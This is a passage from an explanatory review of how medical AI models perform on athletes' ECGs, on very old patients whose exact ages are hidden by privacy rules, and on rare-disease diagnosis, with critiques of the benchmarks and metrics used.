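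Data from an Italian registry provide a check on this arithmetic. *Prevalence and significance of ECG abnormalities in athletes* (2026) reports that doctors found 129 abnormal traces, about 1% of the total, and gave all of these athletes further tests. The doctors then barred 25 of the athletes (19%) from competition because of a dangerous heart condition. The registry covered mostly non-elite athletes and included only selected abnormalities, and its figures do not show how many athletes with normal traces were ill.

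### Hospital-trained models on athletes' traces

Some cardiologists expect AI to improve on rules like these. Tardo and Sharma (2026), in *Cardiac screening in the young for the detection of cardiovascular disease*, see great potential in screening programmes that use it. Jalkh, AlJaroudi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Cardiology*, cite a pooled analysis of 66,479 people in which AI models detected thickened heart muscle with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for a standard rule based on the size of the signal. But thick muscle is often healthy in an athlete. A model that detects it better could raise more false alarms in athletes unless it can also distinguish healthy thickening from disease.

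Nobody yet knows how well AI models detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy from athletes' electrocardiograms. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy in Athletes* (De Medeiros Quirino, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 in hospital and clinic patients, but its search, which ran to June 2026, found only one eligible study of athletes. That study covered 845 athletes, of whom only 99 had a heart ultrasound and one turned out to have the disease. With a single case, a model's measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%.

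A larger study, by De Medeiros Quirino and colleagues, appeared after that search. It tested a set of models trained on hospital patients, without any adjustment, on 1,115 competitive athletes. For a group of heart muscle disorders, the AUC fell from 0.89 in the hospital data to 0.69 in the athletes. At one cut-off, sensitivity and specificity were both 73%, and 6% of positive results were correct.

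Disease is rare among athletes, which explains why a low share of alarms are real but not why the AUC is lower, since AUC does not depend on how common a disease is. Healthy athletes' traces may look more like disease, as the history of the reading rules suggests. Sick athletes may also be at an earlier stage than hospital patients, with fainter signs. Differences in recording equipment could lower the AUC too, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

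Vanegas Müller and colleagues trained neural networks on 88,253 ECGs from the general population and tested them on 161 from Spanish professional footballers. The groups differed in age as well as fitness. *Trust Beyond Metrics* (Vanegas Müller, 2026) gives the average age as 60 in the training data and 26 among the footballers, who were all men. The best network had an average AUC of 0.62 across four kinds of finding. Versions specialised for particular rhythm problems did no better overall.

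In that study, the networks' high F1 scores for detecting downward T waves mean almost nothing, because 98.1% of the footballers' traces had this finding. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. Every network scored 0.99 out of 1, but so would a program that always answered "yes". The general network's AUC on the same finding was 0.50, no better than guessing.

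At least one model did little worse on athletes than on other healthy people. It estimates a person's age from the ECG, and a result more than eight years above the true age counts as a warning. In *Does explainable AI-ECG heart age differentiate pathological from physiological LV remodeling?*, researchers tested it on three groups of 162 people each. The warning appeared for 38.9% of professional footballers, 35.8% of ordinary people without heart disease and 96.9% of patients with heart failure. The difference between the two healthy groups is about five people and could easily be due to chance. Specificity across both groups was 62.7%, which is too low for screening either. Heart failure is also easier to detect than the early disease that screening aims to find.

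### Whether ECG-FM "performed well"

In *Challenges in the application of ECG foundation models to out-of-domain populations*, Goelz, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested ECG-FM, a general-purpose model, on 43 professional athletes. Its developers had trained it on 873,632 ECGs, mostly from clinical settings, to recognise findings such as a slow pulse or a bundle branch block (a delay in the pathways that carry each beat through the heart). The researchers compared its output with a cardiologist's labels and concluded that it "performed well". Averaged across the findings, its accuracy was 0.89, its specificity 0.97 and its sensitivity 0.33.

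An accuracy of 0.89 is easy to reach when most findings are rare. If four of the 43 athletes have a finding, a model that reports it for no one is right about the other 39, so it has an accuracy of 0.91, perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. Goelz and colleagues showed that ECG-FM beat randomly shuffled labels, which is a weak test.

The model's sensitivity was high for slow pulses but low for bundle branch block and even for normal rhythm. With so few athletes, some of these figures may rest on one or two people. The cardiologist labeled what was on each trace but did not record which athletes were ill, so the study could not test whether ECG-FM separates healthy athletes from sick ones.

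It was reasonable to worry that a model trained on patients would attach wrong findings to athletes. This model seldom did, so "performed well" is fair in that respect. The phrase is too generous for a screening tool, though, because the model missed on average two-thirds of the cases of each finding.

### Whether athlete data fixes the problem

None of the models described so far were trained on athletes. In *From Population ECGs to Sports Screening*, Taconne, Marchetti and colleagues trained one on data from 526 competitive athletes, 32% of whom needed further heart tests after screening. A version first trained on about 21,500 ECGs from a public database reached an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for a version trained on the athletes alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

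The experiment shows that general data might help an athlete model. Taconne and colleagues don't report how the pre-trained model performed before and after it learned from the athletes, so it is unclear what the athlete data adds. Their model also learned to predict which athletes needed more tests. Many athletes who get more tests turn out to be healthy, so a model that copies decisions to order more tests may also copy the false alarms.

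Sick athletes are harder to recruit than healthy ones. At a prevalence of 0.3%, a random group of 526 athletes would contain one or two with a dangerous condition, and researchers would have to screen about 100,000 to find 300. Sheikh and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their rules on a separate group of athletes already known to be ill. Developers could test a model the same way, though known cases may be more obvious than undiagnosed ones.

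A University of Oxford researcher presented *SportsECG-FM* (2026), an ECG-reading algorithm designed for athletes, at the ESC's congress on 30 August 2026. The same day, a researcher from a Milan hospital presented the VALETUDO trial, which used AI to analyse ECGs when deciding whether people could take part in competitive sport. The congress listings give no results for either project.

### ChatGPT-5 and 2,950 athletes' traces

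People can also upload a heart trace (ECG) to a general chatbot. In *ChatGPT's Limitations in Athlete ECG Interpretation*, Palermi, Vecchiato and colleagues (2026) gave images of ECGs from 2,950 competitive athletes at several Italian centres to ChatGPT-5. Doctors had diagnosed heart or circulatory disease in 450 of the athletes after full medical investigation. For each image, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to rate the likelihood of disease from 0 to 100.

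The AUC was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), so the scores did about as well as random guessing. At least half of the athletes scored 0, whether or not they were ill.

Palermi and colleagues report results at what they call the optimal cut-off, but these cannot be right. Sensitivity was 20.7% and specificity 67.0%, so a third of the healthy athletes were flagged but only a fifth of the sick ones. Flagging nobody would have scored higher on the measure they used to choose the cut-off, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The counts also conflict with the paper's description of the scores. At least a quarter of the 450 sick athletes scored 2 or more, and any score of 1 or more passes the cut-off, yet only 93 of them, about a fifth, were flagged. The finding that ChatGPT missed 56 sick athletes with plainly abnormal traces depends on the same cut-off. The AUC is the better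 guide because it does not.

The test was hard. ChatGPT received no age, sex, symptoms or family history, and the instruction to output only a number prevented it from explaining its reading. Many of the diagnoses, such as high blood pressure or a hole between two heart chambers, may not show clearly on an ECG. The researchers repeated the analysis with only the 177 sick athletes whose conditions they considered detectable and again got 0.52. That group still included people with abnormal coronary arteries, which Riess and colleagues say a resting ECG often misses.

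The result also doesn't show that ChatGPT-5 was worse with athletes than with other people, because the study had no comparison group of ordinary patients. Not all of the athletes were professionals, either. Palermi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT had an AUC of only 0.57 when looking for heart attacks in ECG images. If the model reads everyone's ECGs badly, including athletes', the remedy is to improve its ECG reading in general. Later versions may already be better.

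### Wearables and kidney estimates

A watch that warns of a slow pulse at a fixed limit of, say, 40 beats a minute would alert a healthy rower every night. *Comparative performance of wearable ECG devices for heart rhythm monitoring* (2026) addresses a separate question, how well these devices record heart rhythm in endurance athletes. A Hasselt University researcher presented the study at a cardiology congress that April, but its listing gives no figures.

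Kidney tests can mislead in very muscular people for a similar reason. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. A high level normally means the kidneys are removing too little, but a muscular person also makes more of it. The formula that turns the level into an estimate is a small model fitted to many people, and it has no input for muscle mass.

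Two 25-year-old men can have equally healthy kidneys even if the second makes 50% more creatinine because he has more muscle. If the first man's level is 1.0 mg/dL, the second man's is 1.5. The widely used 2021 CKD-EPI equation gives the first man a filtration rate of about 107 (in millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size) and the second about 66, not far above 60, the level below which doctors start to consider chronic kidney disease. Doctors can check the second man's result by measuring cystatin C, a protein whose level depends much less on muscle. They can also compare his result with his own earlier ones, as the athlete biological passport does to detect doping.

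## The very old, whose exact ages are missing from the data

Widely used hospital datasets in the United States leave out the exact ages of patients over 89 to protect their privacy. Researchers using these datasets often cannot tell a patient of 90 from one of 108, and a model trained on this data often cannot take the difference into account.

### The rule on ages over 89

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) limits how hospitals and insurers share records that identify patients. The limits no longer apply once the records are de-identified. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes two ways to de-identify records.

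Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital removes a fixed list of details, including names, phone numbers and all ages over 89. It may put everyone aged 90 or older into one category instead. It can normally keep a patient's year of birth, unless it reveals an age over 89. Under the Expert Determination method, someone with statistical expertise can approve more detailed data after finding and documenting that the risk of identification is very small. HHS acknowledges that de-identification loses information and may make the data less useful.

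MIMIC, a series of databases built from the records of a Boston hospital, is a standard source of data for medical AI. MIMIC-IV gives each patient's age in one reference year. According to MIMIC's *patients table*, anyone over 89 in that year is recorded as 91. Researchers calculate a patient's age at a later admission by adding the years that have passed. Suppose a woman is 99 in her reference year and returns at 102. Her calculated age is 94, which is eight years too low. A man who was 88 in his reference year and returns six years later has the same calculated age, though his is correct.

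The creators of the older MIMIC-II handled the problem differently. According to PhysioNet's *De-identification of patients' data*, they shifted the birth dates of patients over 89 so that these patients appear to be 200 years old at their first admission. They also removed patients who turned 90 during a hospital stay. This step mostly removed people with long stays, because a 30-day stay is ten times as likely as a three-day stay to include a birthday.

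An age of 200 does little harm to a model based on decision trees, which only compares each value with a limit. In a model that adds a fixed amount of risk for each year of age, an age of 200 could produce absurd predictions. Deleting impossible ages would avoid this but would also remove every patient over 89.

Other datasets leave out the very old entirely. *EHRSHOT* (2023), a benchmark for medical AI models built from the records of 6,739 patients, excludes everyone over 88. Its scores therefore don't measure how well a model performs on a 95-year-old.

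### What a model can learn from merged ages

A model can still learn a good deal about patients over 89 as a group, including how their blood tests and previous illnesses relate to their outcomes, but not how risk changes between 90 and 105. Developers cannot measure its accuracy on centenarians, because nothing in the data identifies them.

Hong Kong records, which keep exact ages, give an idea of how much the missing ages matter. In *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100*, Mak, Yue and colleagues (2025) followed 174,606 people aged 85 to 105. Within a year, 13.3% of those aged 90 to 94 died, as did 20.4% of those aged 95 to 99 and 27.8% of those aged 100 to 105. If these records had merged all ages over 89, as US ones do, a model given only age would assign everyone in that group the same risk, 15.5%. That is correct on average for the group but little more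 than half the true risk for centenarians, who make up 4% of it. Blood tests and hospital history would recover some of the difference, since they also change with age.

### Why protecting rare people hides them

The rule makes sense because very old people are easier to identify. Moffatt and Leshin (2024), in *Best Practices in Evolving Privacy Frameworks for Patient Age Data*, give a rule of thumb that the risk a detail adds is inversely proportional to the number of people who share it. In the 1990 census, the United States had 1.02 million people aged 90 or over, but Alaska had only 358. Knowing that a record belongs to an Alaskan over 89 narrows the search to a few hundred people, and an exact age of 104 might leave only one. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) notes that details such as age, gender and postcode do not identify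 a person on their own but may do so in combination. An attacker who knows a rare detail needs fewer others to identify someone.

Publishing a person's rare trait may identify them, but removing it hides them from the developers who train and test models.

Trained models can also leak information about rare people. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the dataset covers only people with HIV, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis. *MACE* (2020) reports a small experiment that corrupted 10% of the images used to train an image generator. On average, the corrupted images were more vulnerable to this attack than the others. The experiment used altered images, not patient records, but the result fits the earlier finding that models tend to memorise unusual examples.

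In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on MIMIC-IV leaked sensitive diagnoses. They gave it part of a patient's record, had it generate the rest many times, and checked whether the diagnosis appeared. With only basic details such as age and sex, the AUC was 0.55–0.62 for three types of diagnosis. With the first 50 entries of the record, it rose to 0.72–0.75. Some of that increase comes from ordinary medical inference, such as predicting HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells.

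The test cannot show whether releasing the exact ages of the very old would be safe, because MIMIC-IV had already merged those ages. Tonekaboni and colleagues also found that the model generated rare medical codes less often than they occurred in the real data, so hiding rare people's details is not the only reason models represent them poorly.

Data holders can restrict access to records instead of merging the oldest ages into one group. Hong Kong's Hospital Authority does not publish its anonymised records, but local universities and government departments can apply to use them. This access let Mak and colleagues study thousands of centenarians by exact age. However, outside researchers cannot easily check the results, and even researchers with access could not verify the patients' dates of birth.

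### The proposal to raise the threshold

Moffatt and Leshin argue that the threshold of 90 is out of date, because the number of Americans aged 90 or over rose by about 84% between 1990 and 2010, to 1.87 million. They assume that a group of 1.02 million was large enough to be safe when the law passed, and calculate that 92 is the highest threshold that gives a group of at least that size in the 2010 population.

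Because women live longer, the threshold could be higher for them. The smallest group the old rule accepted nationally was the 244,000 men aged 90 or over in 1990. Matching that group's size in 2010 would put the threshold at 92 for men and 95 for women. Moffatt and Leshin suggest 93 for data that include the patient's state, partly because the number of Alaskans over 89 had quadrupled.

HHS would have to change the Safe Harbor rule, but an expert can already approve exact ages under the other method, Expert Determination. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) also suggests this method for keeping more precise ages. Moffatt and Leshin add that an expert could offset the extra risk by making other details less precise, for example by merging neighbouring postcodes.

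The proposal is reasonable, but the only argument for its safety is the size of the group. Nobody has shown that lawmakers intended to accept the level of risk that comes with a group of 1.02 million, and a group of that size may be less safe today if attackers have more data to link to it. Moffatt and Leshin also work for Datavant, a health data company with a commercial interest in more detailed records.

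The proposal would change nothing for people at the extreme tail. A threshold of 92 would restore exact ages for people of 90 and 91, who numbered fewer than 850,000 in 2010. A woman of 108 would still be in the top category, because the method is designed to keep about a million people in it.

### Why age predictors make the very old look young

Some models estimate a person's age from a blood sample or an ECG. Researchers often treat the gap between the estimate and the true age as a sign of how fast someone is ageing. At extreme ages, much of this gap is a statistical artefact.

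Suppose a model's typical estimate is 0.8 times the true age plus 11. It estimates a typical 55-year-old's age correctly, but it puts a typical 25-year-old at 31 and a typical 95-year-old at 87. The 95-year-old seems eight years younger than she is, even though she is ordinary for her age.

This happens because the signal is noisy. A blood sample typical of a 95-year-old also turns up in some people of 85, who are far more numerous. A model fitted to minimise squared error predicts the average age of everyone with that signal, which is below 95. For the best such model,

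slope = variance of the estimates / variance of true ages = R²

where the slope is how much the average estimate rises with each year of true age, and R² is the share of the variation in age that the model explains. A slope of 0.8 therefore means an R² of 0.8, or a correlation of about 0.89 between estimated and true age. That correlation sounds excellent, but it still comes with an eight-year error at 95. Only a perfect model has a slope of 1.

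Epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, show this effect. *Centenarian clocks* reports that estimates from three standard clocks had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with true age in people aged 40 to 115, but were too low for centenarians by a median of 12 to 18 years. Clocks built for centenarians did far better. One purpose of such clocks is to check claims of exceptional age, and a standard clock could cast doubt on a true claim.

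El Khoury, Gorrie-Stone and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic underestimation of the epigenetic clock and age acceleration in older subjects*, found that a widely used clock underestimated the ages of older people in every tissue they examined. *Recalibrating the epigenetic clock* reports that in 350 brain samples from people aged 1 to 108, one clock's estimates were generally too low above about 60 and too high below it.

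In *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality*, Pavluk, Theurl and colleagues (2025) applied an ECG model to 48,950 hospital patients in Innsbruck. They called patients biologically younger if their ECG age was at least eight years below their true age, and biologically older if it was at least eight years above. The "younger" patients had an average true age of 70.7, and the "older" ones 53.0. More of the "younger" patients died (26.8% against 17.2%), as one would expect, since they were on average about 18 years older.

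After adjusting for true age, Pavluk and colleagues found that the "younger" patients had a 12% lower risk of death than the middle group and the "older" ones a 45% higher risk, so ECG age does carry useful information. But the adjustment does not correct the ECG age an individual patient sees. The reported correlation and spreads imply that ECG age rises by about 0.69 years, on average, for each year of true age. If that slope held at the extremes, a typical 95-year-old would have an ECG age of about 85 and count as biologically younger. Her ECG age would have to be about 18 years above what is typical at 95 to trigger a warning set at eight years above true age.

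A better method is to compare each person's estimate with the typical estimate for people of the same age. In the first example, the 95-year-old's estimate of 92 is three years below her true age but five years above the typical estimate for 95-year-olds. Working out that typical estimate requires data on people known to be 95, which merged records don't provide.

### Predicting survival after 100

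Mak and colleagues also built models specifically for centenarians. They trained the models on the Hong Kong hospital records of 6,803 people and tested them on the records of another 2,915. The best model had an AUC of 0.707 for predicting death within one year and 0.704 within two. This is moderate accuracy, at the low end of the range for most one-year models for people over 65. A simple logistic regression did about as well as the best model.

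All the models were poorly calibrated for predicting death within five years. By then 82.6% of the centenarians had died, and blood tests from before a person's hundredth birthday may be of little use in predicting who will reach 105. The strongest predictors of early death were low albumin (a blood protein), frequent hospital stays and high urea. Cancer and heart disease were less important predictors than in younger groups, possibly because people who reach 100 have often avoided them.

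The researchers then tested simple models on the larger group aged 85 to 105.

| Age | AUC for one-year death, age and sex only | AUC for one-year death, with albumin, urea and hospital stays added | AUC for five-year death, with the same additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–89 | 0.585 | 0.745 | 0.701 |
| 90–94 | 0.572 | 0.717 | 0.688 |
| 95–99 | 0.545 | 0.682 | 0.686 |
| 100–105 | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.693 |

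One-year predictions of death became less accurate as patients' age increased, but the accuracy of five-year predictions barely changed. The researchers had chosen the added predictors for their value in centenarians, yet these worked best in the youngest group. The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to choosing predictors that suit younger people. Death at 100 may be harder to predict from hospital records, especially since these records lacked direct measures of mobility and mental function.

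The table also suggests that losing exact ages does limited harm to the predictions. Within a five-year band, age and sex alone did little better than guessing, and the blood tests and hospital history improved the predictions much more.

### Intensive care models for people over 80

Doctors have long used scoring formulas to estimate an intensive care patient's risk of death. Nobody had designed or tested these formulas specifically for patients aged 80 or over, so de Rooij, Abu-Hanna and colleagues developed a model from 6,867 Dutch patients in that age group in *Identification of high-risk subgroups in very elderly intensive care unit patients* (2007). Data on the oldest patients were scarce. *Very old patients admitted to intensive care in Australia and New Zealand* reported only 1,056 patients aged 90 or over, 0.88% of admissions.

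Far more data are available now. In *Validity of ICU prognostic risk stratification tools in the oldest patients*, Suh, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) tested four scores on 40,910 patients aged 90 or over in the same two countries. The best, ANZROD, had an AUC of 0.870 for death in intensive care and 0.768 for death within a month. All four scores overestimated short-term deaths and underestimated long-term deaths. Suh and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for comparing hospitals but of limited use for decisions about individual patients.

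ANZROD also ranked centenarians well. *Critical illness at extreme age* (Raykateeraroj, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 for death in intensive care and 0.82 for death in hospital among 460 of them. Severity of illness was strongly linked to death. Age was not, but half the patients were between 100.3 and 102 years old, which left little room for age to make a difference. The study is good evidence that models don't always fail at extreme ages. However, the AUC for death in intensive care rests on only about 18 deaths, so its margin of error is wide, and the patients were a select group, two-thirds of them admitted for surgery.

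Simpler scores can do worse. *One Score Fits All?*, a review of early warning scores for older people in emergency departments, cites a Danish study of NEWS, a score based on vital signs. In that study, NEWS underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80.

Fitting models to separate age groups may help. *Age-Specific Prognostic Models for Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury* (Jin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used US records of 3,662 patients who had sudden kidney damage during sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SOFA, a standard score based on failing organs, was less accurate in patients over 80 (AUC 0.657) than in those under 65 (AUC 0.691). The age-specific models had AUCs of 0.753 under 65, 0.769 from 65 to 80 and 0.770 over 80.

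However, the model for the oldest group is not ready for use. It had a sensitivity of 79.7% and a specificity of 61.5%, so among the 884 patients over 80, of whom 254 died, it would flag about 202 who died and 243 who survived. This group had fewer deaths than the 300 the researchers had planned for, and they did not test the model on patients from other databases. According to the study's abstract, the model also uses the length of the intensive care stay, which doctors do not know until the stay is over.

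A model's accuracy for some older patients may depend more on the hospital than on their age. ELDER-ICU is a machine learning model, trained on US data, that predicts hospital deaths among intensive care patients aged 65 or over. In *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it at 12 centres in four countries. The AUC was between 0.804 and 0.864 in the United States and Austria, but 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China. Retraining on local data raised the South Korean figure by 0.066 and the Chinese figure by 0.076. All the patients were 65 or over, so old age alone cannot explain the drop. These figures also combine people of 66 with people of 96, so they could hide a failure among the very old.

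### Chatbot advice for older users

*Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* (Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 25 fictional health profiles of people asking about fasting, exercise or supplements, with the wording varied to produce 1,000 test cases. All seven models scored highest on the oldest group, the "geriatric" profiles. GPT-4o, the best model, had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 on these, compared with 0.67 on the young profiles and 0.63 on the middle-aged ones.

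Age may not be the cause, because several of the older profiles described common problems such as osteoporosis and heart disease, while several of the younger ones involved less common hormonal disorders. Jarchow and colleagues did not test the same illnesses at different ages, which would have separated the effects of age and illness. The models date from early 2025 or before, and one of the seven, GPT-4o mini, graded all the answers, including its own. The study counts anyone over 60 as "geriatric" and has only seven such profiles, so the result cannot show how well a chatbot advises a 95-year-old.

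## Patients with rare diseases

Suppose a disease affects one person in 50,000, and a patient has findings that are 1,000 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

If a disease affects 1 in 50,000 people, the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 49,999 before any evidence. Evidence that multiplies those odds by 1,000 raises them to about 0.02, a probability of roughly 2%. Strong evidence for a rare disease can still leave it unlikely, so even an AI model that reasons perfectly may rank it well below other diagnoses.

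### A correct bet that loses

Suppose a rare disease affects 100 people in a population of five million. All of them have the same clinical findings, and so does one in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 5,000 people. If 3,000 of these have an unusual form of one common illness, a perfect reasoner names the common illness first. That answer is right for 59% of the people with these findings but wrong for all 100 who have the rare disease. Naming the rare disease first would be wrong for the other 5,000.

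A model can also miss the rare disease because it never learned about it, or because it gives the disease one chance in a million when the evidence supports one in 50. Counting how often the correct diagnosis comes first can't distinguish these mistakes from cases where the model was right to rank a more common illness first. Better checks are whether the model is well calibrated across many similar patients and whether its ranking changes when new evidence arrives. For example, an independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for the rare disease would raise its probability from 2% to 95%, and a model that still ranked the common illness first would be wrong.

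Most tests of AI on rare diseases include only patients who have one. In this example, the test would include only the 100 people with the rare disease. The perfect reasoner would score zero, and a program that always named the rare disease would score 100%. Researchers can make the test fairer by telling the model that the answer is a rare disease, which rules out the common illnesses. The score then measures how well the model tells rare diseases apart, but not whether it would suggest a rare disease in an ordinary clinic or how many false alarms it would raise there.

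### What a good answer owes the patient

For the patient, the order of the list matters less than whether a doctor runs the test that would settle the question. If p is the probability of the disease, testing is worthwhile when

p × benefit of finding the disease > (1 − p) × harm of testing someone without it

If a patient has a 2% chance of having a rare disease, testing for it is worthwhile only if the benefit of finding it is at least about 50 times the harm of the test. A blood test for a fatal but treatable disease easily meets that threshold, while a brain biopsy for an untreatable one probably doesn't. A good answer can therefore put the common illness first, as long as it also names the rare disease, gives its rough probability and explains which test would tell the two apart.

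If twenty rare diseases each have a 2% chance of explaining a patient's symptoms, there is a 40% chance that one of them does. A ranked list of single diseases makes this easy to overlook, because none of them belongs at the top. Sequencing the patient's genome can check for many of them at once, so the best advice may be to see a geneticist.

### Three tests with very different results

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with Exomiser, an older program widely used in genetics laboratories. Exomiser compares a patient's findings with the recorded profile of each genetic disease. The test used 5,213 published cases covering 378 diseases. The models received each patient's age, sex and an average of 16 findings from a standard medical vocabulary. The best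 language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases and in its top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser's figures were 35.5% and 58.5%.

Several of the researchers belong to the group that developed Exomiser. Exomiser's disease profiles come from medical literature that may include some of the reports behind the test cases, which would give it an advantage. But the comparison left out the genetic data that Exomiser normally uses. With that data, Exomiser ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from a British genome project.

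Hospital records are much messier than published cases. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. A language model searched their notes for rare diseases, and medical students confirmed that 145 patients had at least one. The researchers then gave each patient's findings, about 128 on average, to five open models (models anyone can download) and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first 20% of the time and in its top ten 40% of the time. Many of the findings may have been unrelated to the rare disease, since hospital patients often have several problems at once.

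The third test seems to show AI far ahead of doctors. *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 152 Chinese case reports stripped of genetic results, biopsies and other details that would give away the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.9%, and "human physicians" scored 26.3%.

The physicians' results came from a single kidney specialist. The researchers had recruited three physicians, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The third worked through all 152 cases, which included nerve, metabolic and immune diseases far from kidney medicine, and could not always think of five possible diagnoses. The study shows that a language model can cover more kinds of disease than one specialist, but it didn't compare the model with a team of doctors from the relevant specialties.

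### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap between 78.9% and 23.6% comes from different ways of counting correct answers. Ao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere in a list of five. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 15 studies, reports that Claude ranked the right disease first in 64.5% of the same cases.

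The diseases also differed in rarity. The meta-analysis estimated that 1.7% of those in the Chinese set were ultra-rare, affecting fewer than one person in a million, compared with 52.8% in the collection that Reese and colleagues used. The Chinese cases also included a medical history, an examination and routine laboratory results, whereas Reese and colleagues supplied a list of coded findings. Language probably mattered little, since *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) found similar accuracy across ten languages.

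Models can score higher when they are given a general description of a disease instead of a particular patient's symptoms. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o reached 90.1% accuracy on 121 rare diseases, working from general descriptions of their symptoms. That figure includes cases where the correct disease was not the model's main diagnosis but one of five alternatives. Without those cases, accuracy was about 78%.

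Published cases may also be in a model's training data, in which case the model might recall an answer it could not otherwise work out. The meta-analysis found a high risk of this in 18 of the 19 results it pooled. But recall alone cannot explain why the three tests disagree, because both the high-scoring Chinese cases and the low-scoring cases from Reese and colleagues came from published reports.

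Graders can also score the same answer differently. Reese and colleagues mention an earlier study of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which two graders agreed on only 66% of scores. Their own study avoided this disagreement by using software to match each answer to a disease catalogue.

### Models that look things up

Newer models working from memory alone mostly don't do much better than these older models. On LIRICAL, a set of 370 published cases, older language models working alone scored between 25.7% and 38.1% in the meta-analysis. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports 35.1% for the much newer GPT-5.4.

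Access to outside knowledge makes a much bigger difference. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), published in *Nature*, introduced DeepRare, which combines language models with more than 40 specialised tools and current medical sources. According to the meta-analysis, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in about 57% of 5,426 cases, compared with about 26% for its underlying model alone. On LIRICAL, it scored 39.5% without its library of 67,795 solved cases and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. Such a library can't help the first patient with a disease, because it has no earlier case to match.

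In June 2026, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues presented liteOdyssey, a system that needs no such library. It gives a language model medical databases and a written procedure for using them. The model first makes an initial assessment from the patient's most specific findings, then searches for candidate genes and gathers evidence for and against each disease. If the evidence is weak, it looks for recently described conditions. Before answering, it compares its leading diagnosis with rarer diseases that might fit better. The researchers developed the procedure by running the system on 50 practice cases, having a second model find errors in the reasoning, and letting clinicians decide which corrections to keep.

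On 1,243 published cases, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first 59.3% of the time, against 26.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. It did just as well on the 679 diseases absent from the practice cases. The table below shows the results as the researchers added liteOdyssey's parts one at a time. The last column covers 150 cases whose diseases they could not link to Orphanet, a major catalogue of rare diseases. They treated these as a stand-in for new or poorly indexed diseases.

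| What GPT-5.4 had | Right disease first, LIRICAL | Right disease first, diseases with no Orphanet link |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's findings only | 34.3% | 6.0% |
| A better prompt | 36.8% | 4.7% |
| The better prompt and medical databases | 44.9% | 30.7% |
| The full procedure and its tools | 55.9% | 60.7% |

These scores required an exact match to a disease's catalogue number. That may understate the accuracy of a model relying only on its training, which could identify the right disease but give the wrong number. With a more lenient grader, the model alone scored 10.7% on the diseases with no Orphanet link, still far below the full system.

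This result supersedes the conclusion that Reese and colleagues drew from models working alone. liteOdyssey scored 59.6% on cases from the same collection, well above the 35.5% they reported for Exomiser, although the two studies used different selections of cases. One of liteOdyssey's tools, which ranks genes by the patient's findings, comes from the group that developed Exomiser, so the system builds on the older methods rather than replacing them.

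However, the system can search medical papers, and the test cases come from medical papers, so it might find the report that a test case came from. A fairer test would use unpublished cases.

### Whether rarity or poor description causes the errors

The meta-analysis compared sets of test cases by how many of their diseases were ultra-rare. All scores below are for ranking the right disease first.

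| Test set | Cases per disease | Ultra-rare diseases | Language models alone | Best system with extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese case reports | 2.3 | 1.7% | 64.5% | no result |
| RAMEDIS | 8.4 | about 5% | 35.5–42.5% | 72.6% |
| MAC Medline | 1.0 | 30.1% | 16.2–19.7% | 34.1% |
| LIRICAL | 1.5 | about 45% | 25.7–38.1% | 56.0% |
| Phenopacket Store (source of the cases in Reese and colleagues) | 7.2–8.5 | 52.8% | 15.4–23.6% | 41.4% |

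Across the test sets, accuracy was 5.8 percentage points lower for every ten-point increase in the share of ultra-rare diseases. But models did worse on MAC Medline than on LIRICAL, even though MAC Medline has fewer ultra-rare diseases. The sets also differ in how their cases were written and which models researchers tested on them. The meta-analysis could match only about half the diseases in the Phenopacket Store to prevalence data. The trend therefore doesn't establish that rarity itself causes the errors.

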